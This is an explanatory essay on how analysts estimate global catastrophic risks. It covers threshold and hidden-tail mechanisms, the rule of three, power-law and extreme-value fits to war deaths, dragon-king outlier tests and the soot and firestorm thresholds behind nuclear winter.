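# Threshold effects and hidden tail mechanisms in global catastrophic risk assessment

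## How a large disaster can work differently from a small one

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Candidates include nuclear war, pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. The term has no agreed lower limit. In their edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) deliberately leave the boundary vague. They exclude an earthquake that kills 10,000 people, include a pandemic that kills 10 million, and leave the cases in between open. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) use the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, as a rough benchmark. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no number and refers to events that "significantly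 harm or set back human civilization" at the global level (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

Many disasters in history have killed more than 10 million people, including the Black Death, the influenza pandemic of 1918 and the two world wars. Analysts can't estimate the likelihood of the largest disasters by counting them, because there are too few, so they usually start from smaller ones. A hazard's severity distribution describes how often events of each size occur, and its tail covers the largest. Analysts fit a curve to the sizes with plenty of observations and extend it into the tail. This step assumes, as *Dragon-kings* (2012) states, that small, large and extreme events belong to one population and share the same underlying mechanism. The assumption can fail, and Didier Sornette calls an extreme event produced by a different mechanism a "dragon king".

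When a large disaster works differently from a small one, it often involves a threshold, a value of some quantity beyond which a system behaves differently rather than just more strongly. A river behind a five-metre levee can rise from two metres to four without flooding the town. If it rises from four to six, the town floods, and a century of losses from lower water can't be used to estimate the damage. A hidden tail mechanism is a process that makes the largest events worse but leaves no trace in the record of smaller ones.

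Losses can be out of proportion to their cause even when no threshold is crossed. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, it cost billions of dollars in lost trade income. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this amplification, and note that it can also happen when two hazards coincide and do more damage together than they would separately.

### Four ways in which scale changes the mechanism

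The top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens, is a more consequential barrier than the levee. Smoke from an ordinary fire stays below it, and rain washes the smoke out within days or weeks. Smoke that rises above it is out of the rain's reach and can stay up far longer, even if the smoke itself is no different. Whether smoke crosses the barrier depends on more than the size of the initial event. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that wind, temperature and precipitation affect whether a nuclear explosion sets off a firestorm, so one bomb could cross the threshold while an identical bomb does not.

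Growth can also begin to sustain itself through positive feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. In a power grid, for example, the failure of a few elements can make others fail (Schweitzer 2026, in *Resilience*). If each failure causes g further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 + g + g² + … failures in total. As long as g is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − g), which gives two failures at g = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. At g = 1 the sum no longer converges. Above 1, a cascade that does not die out early continues until too few elements remain that can still fail. The same calculation applies to disease outbreaks, with new cases in place of failures.

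This mechanism is probably the least hidden of the four, because the feedback already operates below the threshold. If cascades average ten failures, g is about 0.9, and an engineer can track any increase. This inference fails if g rises with the size of the event, as it would in a grid where the surviving lines are already close to their limits.

In other systems, a large enough shock can push the system out of a stable state. Negative feedback, which damps a change instead of enlarging it, normally keeps the system in that state. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare such a system to a ball in a valley. After a small shock, the ball rolls back down. A shock that pushes it over the ridge sends it into the next valley, where negative feedback keeps it. The ball stays there after the shock ends, whereas a levee stops overflowing when the river falls. A threshold is called a tipping point when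 removing the shock does not reverse the change.

A system can also become less able to withstand shocks while appearing unchanged. Schweitzer gives the example of a bridge that erodes unnoticed for years until an earthquake destroys it. Every tremor the bridge survived was recorded as a success, but those records didn't measure how much strength it had left.

Finally, many parts can fail together. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment in which a hundred ladders lean against a wall and are then tied to one another. Each ladder is now much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each loose ladder has a 1 percent chance of falling in a given year, independently of the rest. On average, one ladder falls each year, and the chance that all hundred fall in the same year is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the tied row has a one in a thousand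 chance of falling each year, the average drops to one fallen ladder every ten years, but total collapse goes from practically impossible to expected once in a thousand years. An inspector who watched the tied row for fifty years would very probably see no falls and conclude that tying the ladders together had made them safer.

International trade lets a market cover a local shortfall from elsewhere, but the same connections let a large failure spread. The shift from absorbing shocks to spreading them is sharper when the parts of a system are alike. In a model that Schweitzer describes, agents with almost the same resistance to a shock either nearly all survive or nearly all fail, and a small change in conditions determines which. When resistance varies, the more resistant agents stop the cascade and only part of the system fails. Banks with enough capital to absorb their losses have halted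 bankruptcy cascades in this way.

These mechanisms can occur together in one disaster, and the connections between parts are not always physical. Schweitzer cites the 2011 tsunami, which disabled three reactor blocks at Fukushima in Japan and within days led to the shutdown of seven nuclear plants in Germany, a link that no engineering model of a reactor would have included.

An effect can also saturate, meaning that each additional unit of cause adds less than the one before. If a pane of dark glass stops half the light that reaches it, a second pane stops only a quarter of the original light and a third only an eighth. Similarly, a fire has fewer buildings left to burn as it spreads, and an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. Extrapolating from small disasters overstates the tail if it ignores saturation and understates it if it ignores a threshold. Analysts cannot tell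 which error they are making from the shape of the curve at small sizes, so they need to understand the process that dominates at the size in question.

### Two hundred events without a catastrophe

The error can be large. Suppose a hazard has struck 200 times and an ordinary event kills 1,000 people on average. Each event also has a 1 in 500 chance of starting a second mechanism that kills 10,000 times as many. An event that did so would kill 10 million people, enough for a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard.

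The chance that none of the 200 events started the second mechanism is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or 0.67. So about two times in three, a historian would find 200 modest disasters with an average of 1,000 deaths. The true expected loss per event is 0.998 × 1,000 + 0.002 × 10,000,000, or about 21,000 deaths, which is 21 times the observed average. The second mechanism, which caused none of the recorded deaths, accounts for 95 percent of the expected deaths. More careful casualty figures for the 200 events would make the observed average more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

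In the remaining third of cases, the average from the record is too high. With probability 0.27, the record contains exactly one event of the deadly kind, which raises the average to about 51,000, more than twice the true value. With these numbers, no record of 200 events has an average close to 21,000.

How much a hidden mechanism matters depends on both its probability and its severity. If it starts with probability p and is k times as deadly as an ordinary event, the true expected loss is 1 + p(k − 1) times the ordinary loss. At a probability of 1 in 500, a mechanism 100 times as deadly would raise the expected loss by about a fifth, which most planners could accept. A mechanism 10,000 times as deadly would raise it to about 21 times the ordinary loss and account for about 95% of the total.

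### What a clean record can establish

The 200 events do put an upper limit on the probability of the second mechanism. Under the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications. In their derivation, each trial has probability p of producing the event, so the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30.

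Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

For the 200 disasters, the ceiling is 1.5 percent. At that probability, the expected loss would be about 150,000 deaths per event, 150 times the observed average of 1,000. A clean record of 200 events is compatible with either figure. To be 95 percent confident that the second mechanism adds no more than 1,000 expected deaths per event, we would have to show that its probability is below 1 in 10,000. That would take 30,000 events without an occurrence, and few serious hazards have a record that long.

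Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate rather than a ceiling, where n is the number of events. For 200 events this gives 0.002, which happens to be the true value in the example. But the formula depends only on n, so it would give the same answer for a mechanism that is physically impossible.

The rule also requires that the trials took place under the conditions being assessed. By late January 1986 the American space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which by the exact formula puts the upper limit on the chance of losing a crew at about 12 percent per flight. The shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January at 36°F (2°C). According to AccuWeather, this was 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than any previous launch, so none of the 24 earlier flights had tested a launch at that temperature. The rubber rings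 that sealed the joints of the booster rockets worked poorly in the cold, hot gas leaked through one joint, and the crew died.

Thresholds make this condition very hard to meet. Suppose the second mechanism can start only in events above a certain size, and just three of the 200 were that large. The other 197 provide no evidence about it. With n = 3, the exact formula gives a ceiling of 63 percent. If none of the 200 were that large, the record gives no ceiling. Dependence between trials also reduces the effective number of trials, since a hundred ladders tied together in a row amount to a single trial.

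### Known mechanisms and unimagined ones

The people who made Challenger's seals knew of their weakness. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the contractor had at first advised in writing against a launch below 53°F, and that those who decided to launch did not know of this advice. The mechanism was known, though its probability that morning was in dispute. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, is similar because researchers can name the steps but disagree about the amounts. An analyst can include a mechanism like this in the sum by putting a range on p and k, and then look for an experiment or a model that narrows each range, even though the answer may be uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

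A risk estimate that adds up known mechanisms leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Arnscheidt and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" to mean that people know neither the full set of possible outcomes nor their likelihoods. More data on the known mechanisms does not reduce this uncertainty, but a record of outcomes can help because it includes disasters whatever their cause. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from the 200,000-year survival of *Homo sapiens* that the annual chance of extinction from all natural causes, including those no scientist has yet imagined, is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

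One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and found that it less than doubles the ceiling if the ability to study one's own past arises by a single chance step, because lucky survivors in a very dangerous world would typically have a short history. The ceiling fails only if that ability takes a fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

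The bound assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it gives no guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. For those dangers, the count of years has to start when the danger first appeared. Applying the rule of three to the years since 1945 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 27 a year on the chance of extinction from the hazards of the nuclear age. For a technology that is five years old, this method gives no useful limit.

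## What records of past wars and disasters say about larger ones

The rule of three uses only the fact that a catastrophe has not yet happened and ignores the sizes of past events, which may be more informative. For example, wars that kill at least a million people might be a quarter as common as wars that kill at least 100,000, and wars that kill at least 10 million a quarter as common as those that kill at least a million. Extending this series to a billion deaths and beyond assumes that the ratio stays the same for larger wars.

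### Extending a curve beyond the data

The curve behind this example is a power law. It gives the probability that the size X of an event exceeds some value x as

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^−(α−1)

where x_min is the smallest size at which the pattern holds and the exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. At α = 1.6, an event ten times larger is 10^−0.6 times as likely, or about a quarter. An event a thousand times larger is about one sixtieth as likely. The factor for each tenfold step is the same wherever one starts, and no other curve has this property. It suits processes without a natural size, such as an earthquake that begins as a small slip and simply keeps going. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, collects examples that include earthquake energies, landslide areas, forest fires, film revenues and wars.

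To use the curve, an analyst chooses x_min, estimates α from the n events above it (usually with α = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min)), checks whether other curves fit as well, and multiplies the resulting probability by the number of events expected per year. These choices matter even with identical data. From the same list of 118 wars fought between 1816 and 1980, Roberts and Turcotte obtained an exponent of 1.4 and Mark Newman obtained 1.8. A war a thousand times larger is one sixteenth as likely with an exponent of 1.4 and one 250th as likely with 1.8.

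Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high cutoff, offers a more flexible curve. In the 1970s Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a cutoff u approach a single family of curves as the cutoff rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution, which researchers have also used to forecast rare failures of AI systems. Among events larger than u, the probability of exceeding u by more than w is

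(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α − 1 = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−w/σ), which falls much faster. When ξ is negative, the bracket shrinks to zero at w = σ/|ξ|, so no event can be larger than u + σ/|ξ|.

Suppose the cutoff is 1 million deaths and σ is 2 million. With ξ = −0.25, the largest possible event kills 9 million. The table gives the chance that an event above the cutoff exceeds each of three larger sizes.

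| Shape ξ | Over 3 million | Over 9 million | Over 81 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 1.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| +0.25 | 41% | 6.3% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The three curves predict that six, seven or eight of 20 such events will exceed 3 million deaths. Chance alone shifts that count by about two in either direction, so a record of 20 events could not show which curve is right. Yet the probabilities that the exponential and the power law give at 81 million deaths differ by a factor of more than a trillion.

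### The dispute over an extinction-level war

War deaths are a good test of these methods because the record is long. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths. He estimated that any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. These two figures imply a power-law exponent of about 1.5. Wars have broken out about once every two years. At that rate, his estimates imply about a 1.2 percent chance of an extinction-level war between the early 2020s and 2100.

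Published power-law exponents for war deaths run from 1.35 to 1.74. If a power law holds from 1,000 battle deaths, the usual minimum for a war, up to 8 billion, those exponents imply that the chance of a given war killing 8 billion people is between 1 in 260 and 1 in 130,000. The war record may not follow a power law, however. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, in a 2009 paper on power laws in empirical data, found that a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster, was also a plausible fit.

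An analyst can also estimate the risk of extinction from war year by year. The Correlates of War database records combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014. The analyst can double each year's deaths to allow for civilians, express them as a share of the world's population, and fit a curve to the worst tenth of years. By this measure, war killed about 0.3 percent of humanity in the worst year, so extinction would kill a share a little over 300 times as large. The best-fitting power law gives an annual extinction probability of 0.012 percent, close to the 0.015 percent that Braumoeller's figures imply, even though one method counts years and the other counts wars.

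Other curves fitted to the same deaths in the same years give very different probabilities of extinction. The best-fitting generalised Pareto curve has a maximum short of extinction, so its probability is exactly zero. The 100 best-fitting of the 111 curve families in a standard software library give a median annual probability of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16 trillion. Their mean is 0.13 percent, about 20 billion times the median.

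The quality of the fit does not help to choose among the curves either. All 100 explain at least 99.7 percent of the variation, but each is fitted to only four or five points, because the worst tenth of 199 years is about 20 years and the fitting procedure sorts those into four or five bins. Many curves with two or three adjustable parameters can pass close to that few points.

Much of the argument has therefore been about whether to combine the curves by taking their median or their mean. The main argument for the median is that a few extreme models can dominate the mean. When 33 of the models give an average of about 10⁻¹³ and a 34th gives 0.02 percent, adding the 34th raises the mean more than ten-millionfold. Medians have also done better than means at combining forecasts on public prediction sites. The argument for the mean is that only one of the curves can be right. Suppose ten curves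 are equally likely to be the true one, and nine give zero while the tenth gives 0.1 percent. The probability of the event is then 0.01 percent, not the median of zero.

The arithmetic behind using the mean is sound, but each curve needs a defensible weight, and the choice of curves in a software library is not a basis for one. Adding ten more thin-tailed families to the library would lower both the median and the mean, even though there would be no new evidence about war.

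Theory could supply the weights. Supporters of the power law argue that accounts of how wars escalate give it at least some theoretical backing, which most of the 111 families lack. Critics answer that the theory must fail somewhere. Under a power law, going from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion is exactly as likely as going from 800 million to 8 billion, even though the first is impossible. Critics also point out that an annual extinction risk of 0.012 percent corresponds to a chance of about 15 percent that a war that kills a tenth of humanity within a year goes on to kill everyone, which they consider far too high. Supporters consider it high but not absurd, since the Second World War came within a factor of ten or so of killing a tenth of humanity and weapons have improved since. The two sides disagree about what would kill the survivors, which curve fitting cannot show.

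Another objection is that the wars do not all come from one distribution. The Second World War was so large partly because of industrial weapons and global transport, and a third of the database predates 1900. The reply is that conflict deaths as a share of world population show no clear trend over six centuries, and that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by an estimated 89 percent since its peak in 1962. But the remaining capacity is still one that no state had before 1945, and the record of deaths cannot reflect weapons that states have built but not used.

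If the method behind the one-in-16-trillion figure were applied to deaths from asteroid impacts over the past 200 years, it would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible, whereas astronomers can estimate the rate of large impacts from craters and orbits. The figure's defenders respond that recorded asteroid deaths fall short of extinction by a factor of at least 10 million, but war deaths by a factor of only about 300. They also describe the figure as a starting point from history alone, which knowledge of modern weapons may raise. That description is fair, but raising the figure to even one in a million would take extraordinary evidence, and 20 data points can't justify starting with that much confidence.

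Even with a longer record, the estimated risk of extinction from conflict depends heavily on where the tail is taken to begin. Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog allows a rough reconstruction of yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. A power law fitted to the worst 48 percent of those years again gives an annual extinction risk of about 0.012 percent. Fitted only to years in which conflict killed more than 0.1 percent of humanity, it gives about 0.001 percent, and fitted to the worst 32 years, it gives 9 × 10⁻¹². All three fits use the same data and type of curve. The far tail more closely resembles the events of interest, which is a reason to start further out, but the estimate then relies on the few largest events, which are the most distorted by chance.

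### Imposing a ceiling

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use a method that accounts for the limit on how many people a conflict can kill. They compiled data on 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and added a few mass killings by governments, such as those under Stalin and Mao. To compare death tolls across centuries, they scaled each one to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion.

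A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to these tolls has a shape parameter ξ of about 1.6, and its mean is infinite whenever ξ is 1 or more. The average of a record drawn from such a distribution never settles, because sooner or later a new event outweighs all the earlier ones. War deaths cannot have an infinite mean, since no war can kill more people than exist.

Cirillo and Taleb resolve the contradiction by stretching the scale. With L as the lower cutoff and H as the world's population, they replace each death toll Y with

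φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

The standard theory for heavy tails applies to quantities with no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than are alive. Death tolls can be rescaled to remove this ceiling. The rescaling barely changes tolls far below the ceiling, so 72 million becomes 72.4 million, but it greatly increases tolls close to it. With a world population of 7.2 billion, a toll of half the population rises from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, a toll of 99 percent rises to 33 billion, and the ceiling itself moves to infinity. After a curve is fitted to the rescaled tolls, converting the result back to the original scale gives a finite mean. This is called the "shadow mean" because it cannot be seen from the recorded events alone.

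For conflicts that killed more than 145,000 people on the scaled count, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice as high. The ratio falls from 2.9 with a cutoff of 50,000 to 1.85 with a cutoff of a million. These ratios are approximate. Recalculating with the published formula and parameters gives a shadow mean of about 31 million and a ratio of 1.7, closer to the "at least 1.5 times" in the paper's introduction.

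The evidence for a heavy tail is more secure than the multiple. Historians disagree widely about early death tolls, and the 13 million often given for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. To test how much such errors matter, Cirillo and Taleb randomly resampled their conflicts 100,000 times, and ξ fell to 1 or below in fewer than 0.5 percent of the samples. They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were on average 93 years apart, and the gaps varied by more than a century. Seven decades without one are therefore weak evidence that the world has become more peaceful.

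Their ceiling does not settle the dispute about extinction, because it hardly thins the tail below it. They do not give the figures, but their parameters imply that about 1 in 440 conflicts above the 145,000 cutoff would kill more than half of humanity and about 1 in 1,400 would kill more than 99 percent. The stretching converts impossible wars of 30 or 300 billion deaths on the unlimited curve into wars with death tolls just under 7.2 billion. If wars lost momentum after killing a tenth of humanity, the ceiling would be the same but the tail below it would be much thinner.

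### Looking for dragon kings

Sornette argues that many of the largest events do not follow the same distribution as the rest, as every curve so far has assumed. In his example from finance, the Nasdaq share index falls 10 percent on about one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in 4 million years. Crashes of that size have happened several times in recent decades, because falling prices cause more selling. This is hard to see in a table of daily returns, which splits a crash into separate days. When Johansen and Sornette measured each unbroken run of losses as one event, a single curve fitted about 99 percent of the runs, but the great crashes were far larger than it predicted.

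Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, propose two ways to test whether such an outlier is more than luck. One of these, the U-test, fits a power law without the suspected outliers and then calculates how likely the fitted curve is to produce them. They applied it to the 194 British cities with more than 50,300 inhabitants. Under the fitted curve, each city has a probability of 0.00053 of being as large as London. The chance that at least one of the 194 would be that large is 1 − (1 − 0.00053)^194, or 9.8 percent, which is just below the 10 percent threshold they use to classify an outlier as a dragon king.

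Their DK-test does not require an estimate of the exponent. It takes the logarithms of the sizes, ranks them from the largest down, and multiplies the gap below each event by that event's rank. Under a power law, all of these weighted gaps have the same average. The test statistic is

T = (average weighted gap among the r suspected events) / (average weighted gap among the others)

A value far above 1 suggests a dragon king, and a value far below 1 suggests a tail that ends early. London stood out by this test, as did Moscow and St Petersburg together. Paris stood out clearly when its suburbs were counted, with a probability of 0.7 percent. Berlin did not stand out among the 55 largest German cities.

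These results are weaker than they look. At a 10 percent cutoff, about one ordinary tail in ten will fail the test by chance, so testing 13 countries should produce one or two false alarms. In the main comparison of cities, two countries, Britain and Russia, failed the DK-test, about as many as chance would produce. The choice of comparison group also matters. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are unremarkable among the 39 largest American urban areas but count as dragon kings among the largest 14. Pisarenko and Sornette accept this and suggest calling an event a dragon king only relative to a stated group of smaller events.

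The DK-test has almost no power for wars. Under a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least c times the second largest is c^−(α−1). At α = 1.6, one record in four will contain a largest event at least ten times the size of the second largest, with no special mechanism. To reach the 10 percent cutoff, the largest has to be about 46 times the second largest. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, so a future war would have to kill about 3.4 billion for the test to identify it as an outlier.

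Dragon kings are even harder to detect when a record contains several of them. Two giant events of similar size have only a small gap between them, so a test for one outlier can miss both. Testing for too many outliers can cause the opposite error, because the presence of a true giant can make the test flag an ordinary event that is next to it in size. Li, Sornette and colleagues (2024), in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*, rate the DK-test as severely prone to both errors. They also report that seismologists predicted large "characteristic" earthquakes of similar size on particular faults, an idea close to the dragon king, but that later earthquakes did not match the predictions. The earthquake expected at Parkfield in California came in 2004, more than ten years after the end of the forecast window.

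Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, offer a rival test. They fit a power law to the largest 10 percent of events, leaving out the top 1 percent so that possible outliers do not influence the curve. They draw a band around the curve that should contain 95 percent of chance variation, and treat points outside it as likely dragon kings. The three largest American catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004 (Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center) all fell inside the band. German electricity prices had outliers only in some night-time hours, probably because wind farms were producing power when demand was low, while prices in New South Wales, Australia, had them in nearly all daytime hours.

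The two camps also drew opposite conclusions from almost the same record of Nasdaq losses. When Janczura and Weron fitted a curve to all 1,543 runs of losses, as Johansen and Sornette had done, nearly all of the largest tenth lay outside the band, but none did when they fitted it to the tail alone. They concluded that the first curve described the data badly and that dragon kings are "a model dependent feature". *Dragon-kings* argues that if the largest tenth of losses follow a different curve from the rest, that difference is itself the sign of a second mechanism, and that a test confined to the largest tenth will find nothing unusual among them.

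One heavy-tailed curve and a mixture of two lighter ones can fit the same record of event sizes, but evidence about the mechanism from outside that record could distinguish them. Sornette reports such evidence from an experiment on epileptic seizures, in which rats received a drug that strengthens the coupling between brain cells. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest dose they could tolerate, a power law still described the smaller seizures, but there was also an excess of very large ones. The experiment showed that the tail changed when researchers changed the suspected cause, which fitting a curve to an existing record cannot show.

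Hurricanes show that a separate mechanism need not produce a visible bump in the distribution of event sizes. According to *Dragon-kings*, the sizes of rain events worldwide follow a power law and then fall off, because the atmosphere can hold only so much water. Hurricanes don't stand out in that curve, but when Peters, Christensen and Neelin identified them by other criteria, they found that hurricanes extend the tail and make the largest events much more likely. A hurricane draws heat from the sea surface and can sustain itself for weeks, while ordinary cloud clusters soon break up.

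### Mechanisms that have never operated

All of these tests compare large past events with smaller past events. If a second mechanism has never started, as in the example of the 200 disasters, then the exponent, the shape ξ, the shadow mean and the statistic T describe only ordinary events. The record can still put an upper bound on the probability of the second mechanism, but it contains no information about how many people that mechanism would kill.

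The theorem behind the generalised Pareto distribution does not help with extrapolating to larger events, since it describes the tail of whatever distribution produced the data. If a second mechanism exists, the theorem also applies to the full mixture of events, but only above a cutoff so high that the second mechanism dominates, and no recorded event is that large. War databases have this gap for nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. They include the two bombs dropped in 1945 but no deaths from a famine caused by smoke from burning cities.

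A record of past events can become obsolete abruptly. At Maiquetía airport, on the coast of Venezuela, the most rain recorded in a day from 1961 until December 1999 was 140 millimetres. A storm then brought 120, 410 and 290 millimetres on three successive days. *Dragon-kings* reports that Süveges and Davison could explain these totals by separating long wet spells, which have a heavy tail, from short local downpours, which have a limited one. Their data included the storm, however. An analyst working a month earlier would have had 38 years of measurements but far less reason to draw that distinction.

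An unseen mechanism can also make the largest events smaller than the curve predicts. A power law for earthquake energy has an infinite mean, which would eventually require ruptures longer than the Earth's circumference, so above some size earthquakes must be rarer than the power law predicts. Pisarenko and Sornette call events that fall short of the curve "negative dragon-kings", and their tests can detect them once the shortfall appears in the data. If the limit lies beyond the largest recorded event, the tests cannot find it, for the same reason that they cannot find a mechanism that amplifies events.

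Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky proposed in 2004 that wars are limited in size because public pressure to end a war grows as it draws in more of the population, and because only so many states, alliances and fronts can take part. They found that the 13 largest international wars in the database followed a different exponent from the wars as a whole, with fewer enormous wars than a power law predicts. Thirteen wars are weak evidence, and it is unclear whether either limit would restrain a war that ended within hours.

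Some of the limits that shaped the record no longer exist. In the Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870, the armies lost the equivalent of 5 percent of the combined population of the four countries involved, and more than half of all Paraguayans may have died. No army of the time could have carried that war to Asia or Europe. Cirillo and Taleb make the same point about Rome, whose wars could reach Gaul but not Australia. A curve fitted to data from those centuries reflects the limit that distance put on the size of wars, which intercontinental missiles have since removed.

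## Whether smoke from burning cities reaches the stratosphere

The idea that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter comes from studies in the 1980s. In 1982 Crutzen and Birks suggested that attacks on cities would ignite the surrounding forests and cover whole regions in dense but short-lived smoke. A year later Turco and colleagues argued that the cities themselves would matter more, because they hold more fuel per unit of area. Smoke from cities could rise above the weather, circle the planet within weeks and block sunlight for years. Many of the early studies assumed a war between the superpowers with tens of thousands of warheads. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) modelled a much smaller war, in which two subtropical countries explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. These 100 bombs have less than 0.03 percent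 of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals, yet in the model their smoke reduced temperature and rainfall for years.

Past wars cannot confirm or refute that smoke from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. Between February and August 1945, American air raids burned 461 square kilometres in 69 Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for a cooling after those fires but could not formally detect one, because the amount of smoke in the stratosphere, the sunlight measurements and the temperature measurements are all too uncertain. The records fit a small cooling as well as they fit none. A hundred fires the size of Hiroshima's, 13 square kilometres each, would burn almost three times the area burned in Japan, in a much shorter time.

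*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) is a review of the research that the US Congress asked for in its defence legislation for 2021. It traces a sequence in which nuclear explosions start fires, the fires emit soot, the atmosphere carries and alters the soot, and the climate responds, which affects ecosystems and societies. The report includes no modelling of its own and leaves out radioactive fallout. It concludes that uncertainty accumulates because each step starts from the uncertain result of the one before.

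This chain has two early thresholds. Separate fires have to merge into a firestorm, and the smoke has to rise past the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere (the layer where weather occurs) and the stratosphere above. The tropopause is 16 to 19 km high over India and Pakistan and about 11 km over Hamburg.

The mass of soot that the fires emit is a product of four numbers:

E = A × F × C × e

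The soot emitted is the product of the area burned, the fuel per unit of area, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot produced per unit of burned fuel. If 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each burn all their fuel and turn 2 percent of it into soot, they emit about 4.2 teragrams (Tg), or 4.2 million tonnes, when there are 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground. With 1 gram per square centimetre, they emit 0.26 Tg. Fuel also supplies the heat that lifts the soot, so a city with a sixteenth of the fuel may put much less than a sixteenth of the soot into the stratosphere, and possibly none.

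### How separate fires become a firestorm

Hot air rises above a fire, and cooler air flows in along the ground to replace it. When many fires burn close together, their columns of hot air can merge into one, and air then rushes in from every side. This wind fans the flames and holds the edges of the fire in place, so the fire spreads little but burns most of the fuel inside its perimeter. If the outside wind is too strong, it drives the flames along as a moving front instead.

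Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, lists four conditions for a firestorm, which Glasstone and Dolan drew from the mass fires of the Second World War:

- at least about 1.3 square kilometres are burning;
- half the structures in that area are on fire at the same time;
- the ground carries at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, or 40 kilograms per square metre;
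- the surrounding wind is slower than 3.6 metres per second.

Bombing started firestorms in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden. Hiroshima's buildings were mostly wooden, and Hamburg's blocks held 12 to 47 grams of wood per square centimetre. Nagasaki did not have a firestorm, probably because of its uneven terrain. One of the two nuclear attacks in history therefore started a firestorm, and two cases are far too few to estimate the odds in a modern city.

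Most of the energy comes from the fires the weapon starts. The Hiroshima fire released an estimated ten times as much energy as the bomb. For weapons of up to a megaton, the National Academies also consider the dust and debris in the mushroom cloud a minor concern compared with emissions from the fires.

Simulations with WRF-Fire, a weather model that includes wildfires, show why the wind condition might be a threshold. In a 2.5 metre per second wind, a fire with a 2 km radius lifted 11.7 percent of its smoke above 9 km. At 5 metres per second, the share fell to 0.7 percent because the wind mixed cool air into the rising column. The old criterion of 3.6 metres per second lies between these speeds. For a fire with a 4 km radius, the same change in wind reduced the share only from 3.5 to 3.1 percent, because its stronger updraft resisted the wind. The simulated fires burned logging debris and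 never became firestorms, but the results suggest that the share of smoke reaching high altitudes can drop sharply past a wind threshold for a small fire and only gradually for a large one.

The fuel condition is harder to check, because few researchers have surveyed what cities contain. The National Academies cite American estimates of 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre in residential areas, 2.4 in commercial areas and 4.4 in industrial areas, with open ground included. Only the industrial areas meet the firestorm criterion. For South Asia, Toon and colleagues estimated fuel from population density. They started from figures for rich countries, such as 11 tonnes per person, and halved their estimates for the developing world. This gave 12.6 to 94.5 grams per square centimetre for the 50 leading urban targets in India and Pakistan, all well above the criterion.

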